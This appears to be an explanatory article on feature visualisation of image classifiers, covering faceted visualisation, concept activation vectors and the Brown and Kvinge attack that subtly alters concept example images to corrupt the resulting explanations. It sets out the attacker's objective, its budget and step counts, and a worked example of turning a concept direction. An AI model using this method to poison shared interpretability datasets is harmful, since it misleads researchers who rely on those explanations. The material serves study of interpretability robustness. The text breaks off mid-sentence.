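# How altered example images mislead faceted feature visualisation and other visual explanations of neural networks

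## What are feature visualisations, facets and concept examples?

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and uses optimisation to synthesise an image that activates that part as strongly as possible. The image serves as evidence of what the part detects. In a later variant, faceted feature visualisation, the researcher also supplies a small set of example images, such as photographs of faces or buildings, and steers the synthesis towards that kind of content. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that slightly altering those examples can radically change the resulting image.

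Feature visualisation dates from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which tried it on small networks for handwritten digits and patches of natural images, under the name "activation maximization". *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) produced a separate picture for each kind of image that activates the same part of a network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed how to make the pictures legible and included one for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced the faceted variant in a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions.

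### Layers, units and activations

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, and returns a score for every class it can recognise. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, each of which calculates new numbers from the output of the layer before. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit as either a single neuron in a fully connected layer or a single channel in a convolutional layer. A neuron typically multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is its activation. A channel applies the same weights to one small patch of the image after another, so its activation is a map of numbers, one for each position.

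The network that Nguyen and colleagues studied learned from 1.3 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. Its third convolutional layer has 384 channels, two later layers have 4,096 neurons each, and the last has 1,000, one for each class. Units at different depths respond to different patterns. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) found that in MobileNet, a small classifier, early layers respond to edges and fine textures, middle layers to honeycombs and grids, and later layers to patterns resembling fur or eyes.

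An activation is only a number, and feature visualisation turns it into an image. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish feature visualisations, which concern a unit's general sensitivity, from saliency maps, which mark the regions of a single photograph that mattered for the network's response.

### How the optimisation works

Let $f(x)$ be the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image $x$. The aim is to find

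$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} f(x),$$

the image with the highest activation. No formula yields it directly, so researchers climb towards it by gradient ascent. They start from random noise and compute the gradient of $f$, which gives, for every pixel value, how much a small increase would raise or lower the activation. They then take a step of size $\eta$ in that direction,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x),$$

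and repeat. Training a network relies on the same calculus, except that training adjusts the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Erhan and colleagues drew each starting pixel at random between 0 and 1, and after every step they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the images in their dataset. Without some such limit, higher contrast alone could keep pushing the activation up.

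Feature visualisation can maximise different quantities. For a channel, Olah and colleagues mostly used the whole activation map instead of a single position. For a class, they prefer the raw score to the probability the network derives from it, because probabilities across all classes must add up to one. The optimiser can therefore make "ladybird" more probable just by making the other classes less probable, without drawing anything like a ladybird.

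In this bare form the method does not work very well, because the image fills with fine, meaningless speckle to which the unit still responds strongly. Olah and colleagues trace part of the speckle to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand the rest. To reduce the speckle, Nguyen and colleagues maximise $f(x) - R(x)$, where the penalty $R(x)$ grows when neighbouring pixels differ. Neighbouring pixels also differ at the edges of real objects, so this penalty tends to blur the drawing along with the noise.

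Fourier parameterisation partly avoids that drawback. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to the finest grain, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each wave. The optimiser adjusts these coefficients, $z$, instead of the pixels, and the inverse transform turns them back into an image, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$, for the network. Olah and colleagues rescale the frequencies so that each carries equal energy. They apply a similar correction to colour, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. These changes alter the direction of steepest ascent, which makes the optimiser less likely to produce speckle, but they don't alter which images activate the unit most.

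They combine it with small random movements of the image before every step. Speckle tends to depend on exact alignment with the network's grid of computations, while a dog's ear remains recognisable when it moves a few pixels. They pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to five degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding. They ran 2,560 steps per image.

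Researchers disagree about how well the recipe carries over to newer networks. Zhu and Cangelosi used the same two ingredients, with 1,000 steps, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. All four networks gave red-and-black spots for the ladybird class, but the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues that the Fourier method fails on modern architectures however many transformations one adds. It proposes MACO, which holds the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and optimises only the phase, or where the crests fall. The two accounts may differ mainly in how much blur they treat as acceptable. The dispute matters less for the experiments on altered examples, because Brown and Kvinge made their visualisations with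 InceptionV1, the network for which Olah and colleagues tuned the recipe.

### Top-activating images

A simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the network and keep the images that activate the unit most. These are the unit's top-activating images. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) mentions ImageNet as a common choice of probing dataset and notes that this choice determines which concepts can be found.

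Erhan and colleagues noted in 2009 that it is hard to decide how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one raised the activation. If the ten most activating images all show dogs on grass, the unit may respond to the dogs, the grass or both. Olah and colleagues argue that a synthetic image separates causes from things that merely accompany them, because the optimiser adds only what raises the activation. But a synthetic image shows a single extreme case, while a dataset can also supply images that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all.

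In practice people use synthetic images and real top-activating images together. A synthetic image for one GoogLeNet unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues synthesised several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, so fur texture seemed the better guess. The top-activating images broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. To compare the two kinds of image, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked participants to predict a unit's activations. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, against 50% for guessing. They were more accurate with real top-activating images, and answered faster and with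 more confidence.

### Facets and polysemantic units

In Nguyen and colleagues' network, the unit for the class "grocery store" has to respond both to a shopfront seen from the car park and to rows of produce inside, which share hardly any shapes or colours. Each kind of image is a facet of the unit. A unit's facets look different but belong to one idea. For example, a bell-pepper unit has facets for red and green peppers, and a unit that detects dogs' heads has facets for left and right profiles.

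Other units respond to things with no evident connection, and researchers call them polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Bağcı and colleagues give the example of a unit for dogs, violins and oceans. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so several concepts share a unit. Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision side and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% as yet uninterpretable. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% runs from 64% to 88%. The judgement is also partly subjective, because someone must decide whether two kinds of image are related, and the activations don't determine the answer.

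Whether or not the facets are related, the optimiser cannot easily show them all in one image. Goh and colleagues describe two typical outcomes, a nonsensical mixture or a clean picture of one facet with no trace of the others. The clean picture is arguably worse, because the viewer cannot tell from it that anything is missing. Starting again from different noise does not help much. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and mostly got the same pattern each time, which they took as a welcome sign that each unit has one dominant pattern. Their networks were small, but if the same holds for a unit with several facets, repeated runs will keep producing the same facet.

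Nguyen and colleagues therefore changed the starting image. They took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class, recorded the 4,096 activations each produced in a late layer, and compressed these to two dimensions, so that similar images lay close together. They divided this map into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each, and began gradient ascent from that blurred average. For the cinema class, this gave separate pictures of the rows of seats inside, the façade by day and the façade by night. Some of the grocery-store pictures showed so little besides produce that the network classified them first as custard apples or figs and second as a grocery store.

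Olah and colleagues instead synthesise several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one unit, this produced images of several types of ball. The added term can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. Neither method lets the researcher choose a particular facet in advance. Goh and colleagues made this possible by letting the user specify the facet with example pictures.

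### From example images to a concept direction

Concept examples, called "tokens" in some papers, are pictures that a user supplies for this purpose. They must be converted into a mathematical form before an optimisation can use them, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard procedure.

To find the direction for a concept such as "striped", the user gathers a few dozen striped images (Kim and colleagues used about 30 from a search engine in some experiments) and a set of random images for contrast. The network processes both sets up to a chosen layer, and the user writes out each image's activations there as one long list. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels gives 100,352 numbers per image, so each image becomes a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. The user then trains a linear classifier to find weights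 $v$ and a constant $b$ such that $v \cdot a + b$ is positive for the activations $a$ of striped images and negative for those of random ones. This places a flat boundary between the two sets of points. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues call this concept direction a concept activation vector.

The direction reflects whatever sets the examples apart, whether or not the user intended it. When Kim and colleagues fitted a direction to pictures of chief executives and used it to rank images of stripes, the top three all showed pinstripes, presumably because of the executives' suits and ties.

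Brown and Kvinge fitted their directions to only 40 concept images and 50 random ones. In a space of many thousands of dimensions, countless boundaries can separate two groups of so few points, and almost any way of dividing the points into two groups would work. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a direction. They therefore fit the direction many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent. This should catch a meaningless concept, but it varies only the random images, so a flaw common to the concept examples would affect every fit.

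### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation can introduce such a flaw deliberately. It is a small change to an input, computed to produce a large change in a network's response. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that GoogLeNet misclassified a photograph after a change too small for a person to see.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the most that any single pixel value may change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 allows each colour value to move up or down by as many as eight steps, which is about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

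Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changing each by 8/255 can shift the sum by about 4,700 times the size of an average weight. Random noise within the same limit has far less effect because its upward and downward pushes largely cancel out.

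To find a good perturbation, attackers commonly use projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big),$$

where $L$ is the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, such as the classifier's error. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that helps, and then pulls back any value that has strayed beyond the budget, which is the job of $\Pi$. If the aim is to make a quantity smaller, the sign of the step flips. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images and found that nearly all the runs ended at similar values of $L$. A single run may therefore come close to the best that an attacker with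 access to gradients can do, at least for networks of the kind they tested.

Like feature visualisation, the attack uses gradients from a fixed network to change an image. Feature visualisation starts from noise and can move far from it, whereas the attack starts from a real photograph and must stay within a few brightness levels of it. Brown and Kvinge applied the attack to the concept examples, using 20 steps and a limit of 8/255.

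## How does faceted feature visualisation use example images?

Faceted feature visualisation uses its concept examples only once, to fit a concept direction. After that, the optimiser uses only this direction. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes the procedure in a short appendix. The user picks a theme, such as faces, and trains a classifier at one of the network's lower layers to distinguish examples of the theme from generic natural images. This classifier, which Goh and colleagues call a linear probe, gives the concept direction. The user then adds a term containing the direction to the objective and runs gradient ascent as usual. Brown and Kvinge did this with the Fourier parameterisation and random transformations, including colour changes.

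### The facet term

Let $g(x)$ be the activations at the lower layer where the user fitted the direction $v$, and let $h$ be the part of the network between that layer and the chosen unit. The unit's activation is then $f(x) = h(g(x))$. Writing $a$ for $g(x)$, the optimiser looks for the image that maximises

$$h(a) + v \cdot \big(a \odot \nabla h(a)\big).$$

(Goh and colleagues write $f$ for $h$ and $w$ for $v$.) The first term is the ordinary objective. In the second, the gradient $\nabla h(a)$ measures the unit's sensitivity to each lower-layer activation instead of each pixel. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so each entry of $a \odot \nabla h(a)$ is a pattern's contribution, calculated as how strongly the pattern is present times how much the unit depends on it. The dot product with $v$ adds these contributions, with positive weights for patterns typical of the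 examples and negative weights for patterns typical of the contrast images.

A short derivation shows what this does to the picture. Suppose that the layers between the probed layer and the unit only compute weighted sums, replace negative totals with zero, and pool by keeping the largest value. For small changes in $a$, such a network behaves like a single weighted sum plus a constant $k$, so

$$h(a) = \sum_j a_j \frac{\partial h}{\partial a_j} + k.$$

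Putting this into the objective gives

$$\sum_j (1 + v_j)\, a_j \frac{\partial h}{\partial a_j} + k.$$

The facet term changes the weight of each contribution. A contribution with $v_j = 0$ counts as before, one with $v_j = 1$ counts double, and one with $v_j = -1$ drops out. Below $-1$, it counts against the image, and the optimiser tends to remove the corresponding pattern even though the unit responds to it. The gradients and the constant change whenever some total in the network crosses zero, but the relation holds between crossings, and gradient ascent takes small steps.

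The formula has no separate setting for the strength of the steering, so the length of $v$ determines it. Multiplying $v$ and its constant $b$ by ten leaves the classifier's boundary unchanged but makes the facet term ten times as large. Brown and Kvinge fitted their directions with a penalty on large weights, which shortens $v$. Two people who use the same examples but different penalties could therefore get different pictures, with the facet strong in one and barely visible in the other, unless they rescale the directions to a common length.

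A simpler objective would be $h(a) + v \cdot a$, which rewards any activation that resembles the examples. Goh and colleagues found that the version with the gradient produces far better pictures, and they believe the gradient filters out activations that are irrelevant to the unit. They report this from practical experience, without measurements, but the algebra supports it. With the simpler objective, a small increase in $a_j$ changes the objective at a rate of $\partial h/\partial a_j + v_j$. The $v_j$ term is present whether or not the unit depends on that activation, so the resulting image could show a face even if the unit has nothing to do with faces. With the gradient included, the rate is $(1 + v_j)\,\partial h/\partial a_j$, which is zero wherever the unit's dependence is zero.

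But the filter is imperfect, because a unit deep in a network depends at least slightly on many lower-layer activations, and a long enough $v$ can magnify a slight dependence into a vivid picture. A face in a face-facet visualisation is evidence that face-like patterns can raise the unit's activation, but much weaker evidence that faces are an important part of what the unit detects.

### An example with two channels

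Suppose that a unit depends on only two lower-layer channels, one for stripes and one for dots, each with a single activation. The current image gives activations of $(2, 1)$, and the gradient is $(1, 2)$. Stripes are more strongly present, but the unit is more sensitive to dots. The contributions are $(2 \times 1, 1 \times 2) = (2, 2)$, and if there is no constant term, the unit's activation is their sum, 4.

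If the user's examples yield the direction $(1, 0)$, the facet term is $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 2 = 2$. All of it comes from the stripes, and the equally large contribution from the dots adds nothing to it. The table gives the facet term for several directions and how much the whole objective increases per unit increase in each activation.

| Direction $v$ (stripes, dots) | Facet term | Gain from more stripes | Gain from more dots |
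|---|---|---|---|
| No facet term | – | 1 | 2 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $(3, 0)$ | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Without a facet term, the optimiser gains most by adding dots. With the direction $(1, 0)$, it gains equally from stripes and dots, and with a direction three times as long, it gains more from stripes. With $(1, -1)$, which could arise if dots were common in the contrast images, it gains nothing from adding dots. The facet term for this direction is zero for the current image, but it still affects how the optimiser changes the image next. With $(0, 1)$, the same formula steers the optimiser firmly towards dots, so if the fitted direction is wrong, nothing later in the procedure corrects it.

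If the gradient in this example were $(0, 2)$, the unit would not depend on stripes, and the filter would reduce the facet term for $(1, 0)$ to zero. The simpler term $v \cdot a$ would still be 2 and would keep rising as the optimiser drew more stripes.

### Which layer the gradient refers to

Brown and Kvinge write the objective differently, as

$$f_{\ell,i}(x) + v_C^{\ell} \cdot \big(f_\ell(x) \odot \nabla f_{\ell,i}(x)\big),$$

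where $f_\ell(x)$ stands for all the activations of layer $\ell$, $f_{\ell,i}(x)$ for those of unit $i$ in that layer, and $v_C^{\ell}$ for the direction of concept $C$ there. The direction and the unit carry the same layer index. Read literally, this cannot steer anything. The gradient of one activation with respect to the activations of its own layer is 1 for itself and 0 for all the others. The elementwise product therefore keeps the unit's own activation and deletes the rest, and the objective collapses to

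$$(1 + v_i)\, f_{\ell,i}(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the entry of $v_C^{\ell}$ for that unit. As long as $v_i$ is greater than $-1$, the same image maximises this as maximises the plain activation. For a whole channel, the direction could at most give some positions in the map more weight than others. Taking the gradient with respect to the pixels does not help either, because the list of colour values generally differs in length from the layer's activations.

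The appendix by Goh and colleagues resolves the question. It places the linear probe on the lower layers and splits the network there, so the gradient is the unit's sensitivity to an earlier layer. With separate indices, the objective is

$$f_{m,i}(x) + v_C^{\ell} \cdot \big(f_\ell(x) \odot \nabla_{f_\ell} f_{m,i}(x)\big), \qquad \ell < m.$$

Brown and Kvinge probably ran something like this too. Their striped and dotted visualisations of a single InceptionV1 channel look clearly different, and the collapsed version could hardly produce that difference. But they don't name a separate probed layer when describing their set-up, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose one.

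### Facets in CLIP

Goh and colleagues found many units in CLIP that a single picture could not represent. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes work by Ghiasi and colleagues (2022), who identified CLIP features for death and for music that were activated by images that looked even less alike.

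OpenAI's web page about the research, *multimodal neurons*, lists text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature facets, and an unrestricted option. Goh and colleagues took most of the examples from existing datasets. The architecture, indoor and nature examples came from SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. For pose, a further facet, they used the rectangles around objects in VOC2012. For faces, they mixed FairFace, which balances race, gender and age, with Flickr-Faces-HQ. They name no source for the text and logo examples. The choice of faces presumably mattered, because if nearly all had shown smiling young adults, the face facet might have added smiles and youth to every unit's picture.

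The facets were especially useful for units that respond to emotions. These units respond to body language, drawings and slang such as "OMG!" as well as faces, so an unrestricted visualisation may contain no face. With the face facet, Goh and colleagues obtained pictures of smiling, crying and wide-eyed shock for the corresponding units. Units for regions of the world respond to an even wider range of things, including place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and local scripts.

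Separate pictures can also help researchers decide whether a unit is truly polysemantic. Goh and colleagues concluded that the GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cats and cars detects two different things, rather than a shared feature such as the slight resemblance between a cat's eyes and headlights. They based this on its visualisations, which included a complete cat's head with whiskers and, separately, the chrome and corners of a car. In CLIP they found units that fall between detecting a shared feature and detecting unrelated things. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which look similar as written words but have little else in common. They suspect that such units begin with a superficial overlap in one facet and then extend to the rest of each concept, though they have not ruled out coincidence.

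A facet picture does not show how often or how strongly the unit responds to that facet. To find this out for one of CLIP's Africa units, Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. A text facet and a face facet might each produce a convincing picture for this unit, but the pictures would not show which kind of image accounts for most of its activity.

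The published pictures were also selected. For each unit in their overview of CLIP, Goh and colleagues used either an ordinary or a faceted visualisation, whichever illustrated it best. They chose each label after looking at hundreds of images that activated the unit, so the labels are based on much more than the pictures beside them.

Most of these results come from RN50-x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP. Goh and colleagues found multimodal units in CLIP models of every size they examined, but had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest ones and could not explain why. They referred readers to the faceted method but did not report that it solved the problem.

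### Other ways to separate facets

The clustering method of Nguyen and colleagues uses example images to choose a starting point. Nobody has to define a theme, because the facets come from groups that already exist among a unit's images. To map the images, Nguyen and colleagues first reduced each image's activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They then applied t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The k-means algorithm divided the map into a preset number of groups by repeatedly assigning each image to the nearest group centre and recalculating the centres.

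The researcher chooses the number of groups. The ten pictures that Nguyen and colleagues made for the bow-tie class included ties on one person, on two people and on cats. Choosing three groups instead would presumably have merged some of these facets. Averaging 15 images for each starting point worked better than using a single image or averaging 50, 100 or 200.

Units below the output layer have no class of their own, so Nguyen and colleagues collected the 1,000 images, from a set of 50,000, that activated each unit most. In the first two convolutional layers the facets hardly differed. From the third layer upwards they differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in kind, with one facet showing a close-up of an ostrich's face and another a distant pair of ostriches. An earlier method by Wei and colleagues (2015) revealed only two facets per output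 unit.

Once optimisation begins, nothing in the objective keeps the picture within its facet. Starting from the average image makes one outcome more likely, but the optimiser maximises the same quantity as it would from any other start. Nguyen and colleagues present their pictures as the best then available, whereas *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the approach as having only limited success. Both judgements rest largely on how the pictures look. *Feature Visualization* is more positive about a later method by Nguyen and others, which takes varied images from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. The results look the most like photographs, but it can be hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

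Researchers still use clustering to separate a unit's features. *PURE* (2024) uses k-means to split the images for each of 2,048 units in one layer of a network into two groups, and measures the images' similarity with CLIP. For most units, the images within each group resembled one another more than the full set did. That alone is weak evidence of separate features, because splitting almost any collection into two groups of similar items makes each group more uniform. But similarity increased much more for a few hundred units than for the rest, which is more informative because it suggests that these units were more polysemantic.

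The diversity term of Olah and colleagues, which rewards differences between pictures, needs no example images at all. For each picture, the optimiser computes a Gram matrix, a table that records how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} a_{p,i}\, a_{p,j},$$

where $a_{p,i}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table describes which patterns occur together but not where they are. The method comes from style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. Treating each table as one long list of numbers, the diversity term is

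$$C = -\sum_{r} \sum_{s \neq r} \frac{G^{r} \cdot G^{s}}{\lVert G^{r} \rVert\, \lVert G^{s} \rVert},$$

where $r$ and $s$ range over the pictures. Each fraction measures similarity. With only a stripes channel and a dots channel, two identical pictures have a similarity of 1, while a picture of pure stripes and one of pure dots have a similarity of 0. The sum counts each pair twice, so $C$ is $-2$ for the identical pictures and $0$ for the others, and maximising it pushes the pictures apart.

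The pictures may not differ in the ways a person would choose. For the unit that responds to balls, a person might want footballs in one picture and tennis balls in another, but the term rewards any difference, including an unnatural one. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on datasets can separate facets more naturally, but add that these methods may reveal less about how the network will behave on other data.

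Goh built faceted feature visualisation from Olah's diversity method, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Switching from raw activations to contributions helped here too. Goh and colleagues report that the quality of the pictures improved dramatically when they replaced $a$ with $a \odot \nabla h(a)$ in the diversity term.

Some newer methods depend more heavily on individual images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) aims to explain why a unit responded to a particular photograph. It starts the optimisation from that photograph and seeks a result that resembles both the photograph and what the unit detects. *VITAL* (2025) selects reference images from the ImageNet training set, then adjusts a random image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of the reference images. The reference images therefore define the target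 of the whole optimisation.

These methods also differ in how many pictures a flawed example can affect. In the clustering method, the examples come from one unit's own images and affect only that unit's pictures. If someone changed one of the 15 images averaged to make a starting point by 8/255, the average would shift by little more than half a brightness level at any pixel, though the change might also put the image in a different group. Brown and Kvinge did not test methods that average many images. In faceted feature visualisation, one direction can serve every unit above the probed layer, and researchers may share the same examples and reuse them for years. Brown and Kvinge therefore call the examples a single point of failure.

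## What happens to the visualisation when the example images are altered?

When Brown and Kvinge made small, calculated changes to a set of "striped" examples, the visualisations no longer looked related to stripes. They call the method a token pushing attack because it pushes the internal representation of the examples, or tokens, away from the concept they are meant to define. They first described it in 2021 and published it at a computer vision workshop in 2023. To their knowledge, it was the first adversarial attack on feature visualisation. Ordinary random noise changed the pictures almost as much as the attack did in their measurements, though they mention this only briefly.

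### What the attacker can do

Brown and Kvinge assume that the attacker can read the concept examples and replace them with altered copies, either before or after the user collects them. Someone who maintains a public collection of texture photographs, for example, would have this access. They also assume that the attacker has either the network under study, as in the visualisation experiment, or a stand-in whose internal responses are similar enough for the same changes to work on both. The attacker does not change the network's weights, the contrast images or the choice of unit.

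The attack has two versions. In the untargeted version, the attacker wants to change explanations based on the concept as much as possible, in any direction. In the targeted version, the attacker wants explanations based on one concept, such as stripes, to resemble those based on another, such as dots.

### The objective

Ideally, the attacker would search directly for the changes that alter the final picture most. This would be slow for faceted feature visualisation. To test each change, the attacker would have to compute a new concept direction and then generate a new picture for every unit of interest, with hundreds or thousands of steps of gradient ascent per picture. The attacker would also have to know that the user planned to use the examples for faceted visualisations rather than some other explanation.

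Brown and Kvinge avoid both problems by attacking an earlier stage. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ for the image $x$. The attacker gathers images that have nothing to do with the concept and averages their activations, which gives a point $\mu_U$. For each concept example $x_i$, the attacker then looks for the change

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f_\ell(x_i + \delta) - \mu_U \rVert.$$

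The expression on the right is the distance between the altered example's activations and the average, $\mu_U$. The condition below "arg min" limits the change in each colour value to the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. For the targeted version, the attacker replaces $\mu_U$ with the average activations of images that show the other concept.

Projected gradient descent finds the change to each image, which is limited to 8/255. At 20 steps per image, altering 40 examples takes 800 gradient calculations, less than a third of the 2,560 steps that Olah and colleagues used to make a single visualisation.

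The formula does not include the unit, the contrast images or the visualisation objective. It can still disrupt the visualisation because the examples affect the picture only through the concept direction, which depends only on the examples' activations. The same is true of other methods that fit a linear classifier to concept examples. Brown and Kvinge report that the altered examples that disrupt faceted feature visualisation also disrupt TCAV, which uses the concept direction to score a concept's influence on a class. Because the attacker's objective rewards closeness to $\mu_U$ rather than a particular change in the pictures, the attacker has less control over how the pictures change.

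### How a small shift can turn the direction

The example with one channel for stripes and one for dots shows how this can redirect a visualisation. The simplest way to get a concept direction is to subtract the average activations of the contrast images from those of the concept examples. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives nearly the same direction as ridge regression with a strong penalty on large weights, provided the two sets of images are the same size. Brown and Kvinge's classifier also penalised large weights, so the simple method is a reasonable but inexact guide to what happened in their experiment.

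Suppose that the striped examples have average activations of $(4.5, 0.5)$ for stripes and dots, and the contrast images $(0.5, 0.5)$. The concept direction is

$$v = (4.5, 0.5) - (0.5, 0.5) = (4, 0),$$

which is all stripes. The attacker now pushes the examples towards the average of unrelated images, which in this example is also $(0.5, 0.5)$. The attack gets most of the way and moves the examples' average to $(0.6, 0.9)$. The user, who knows nothing of this, fits the direction again and gets

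$$v' = (0.6, 0.9) - (0.5, 0.5) = (0.1, 0.4).$$

The angle between the old and new directions is $\arctan(0.4/0.1)$, or about 76 degrees. The images still look striped to a person, but the new direction points mostly toward dots.

The table shows the effect on the picture for the same unit as before, with activations of $(2, 1)$ and a gradient of $(1, 2)$. The last two columns give the increase in the whole objective per unit increase in each activation.

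| Direction $v$ (stripes, dots) | Facet term | Gain from more stripes | Gain from more dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facet term | – | 1 | 2 |
| Clean examples, $(4, 0)$ | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Altered examples, $(0.1, 0.4)$ | 1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Altered examples, rescaled to length 4, $(0.97, 3.88)$ | 9.7 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

With clean examples, the optimiser gains two and a half times as much from adding stripes as from adding dots, but altered examples roughly reverse that ratio. The new direction is also only a tenth as long, so the steering is weak and the picture would be close to one with no facet term. If the user rescales directions to a common length, the steering towards dots becomes strong. Some classifiers would lengthen the direction automatically. A classifier that must score every concept example at least 1 and every contrast image at most −1 needs larger weights when the two groups are closer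 together.

Most of the turn comes from the loss of stripes. If the difference in stripes had stayed at 4, the difference in dots would have had to reach 16 to turn the direction by the same angle. Once the large difference is gone, a small remaining difference can determine where the direction points. A perfect attack would leave no difference between the averages, and therefore no direction.

An attacker who uses the untargeted version does not choose this leftover, and neither does the user. It depends partly on chance. Schnoor and colleagues show that the covariance of a difference-of-means direction, which describes how it varies from one sample of images to another, is

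$$\mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of contrast images and concept examples, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how much the activations vary within each set. Suppose that each activation has a standard deviation of 1 within both sets. With 50 contrast images and 40 concept examples, each entry of the direction then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/40}$, or about 0.21. For the clean direction, a sideways error of this size is a turn of 3 degrees. For the much shorter direction from the altered examples, it is a turn of 27 degrees, so two users with different contrast images could get quite different facets from the same altered examples.

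More images reduce this random variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept, more than the 40 that Brown and Kvinge used. This recommendation is based on how well the resulting classifiers tell concept images from random ones. But larger sets don't remove a shift that all the examples share. If the attacker has moved every example by about the same amount, the average moves by that amount too, however many examples there are.

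The targeted version replaces the strong stripes component with a strong dots component, instead of leaving a short remainder. If the attacker moved the examples' average to $(1, 3.5)$, most of the way to a set of dotted images at $(0.5, 4.5)$, the direction would be $(0.5, 3)$, which is long enough to produce a vivid picture of the wrong facet.

Because the direction is a difference between two averages, an attacker could also turn it by altering the contrast images. Schnoor and colleagues warn that directions can depend strongly on these images, which users choose rather arbitrarily. Brown and Kvinge altered only the concept examples, reasoning that people reuse them more.

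### The experiment on InceptionV1

Brown and Kvinge visualised all 1,760 channels in four consecutive layers of InceptionV1 (mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and mixed4b) under five conditions. The first used no facet term. The second and third each used a different group of unaltered striped examples and contrast images, to show how much the pictures vary without interference. The fourth added Gaussian noise (independent random changes drawn from a bell curve) to the striped examples. The fifth applied the untargeted attack, computed for layer mixed3b, to the striped examples.

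To compare the resulting sets of pictures, they used a variant of the Fréchet Inception Distance, which researchers normally use to judge how closely generated images resemble real ones. It runs both sets of pictures through another classifier, InceptionV3, records many features of each picture, and compares the averages and the spread of these features. If there were only one feature, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the two sets, the distance would be

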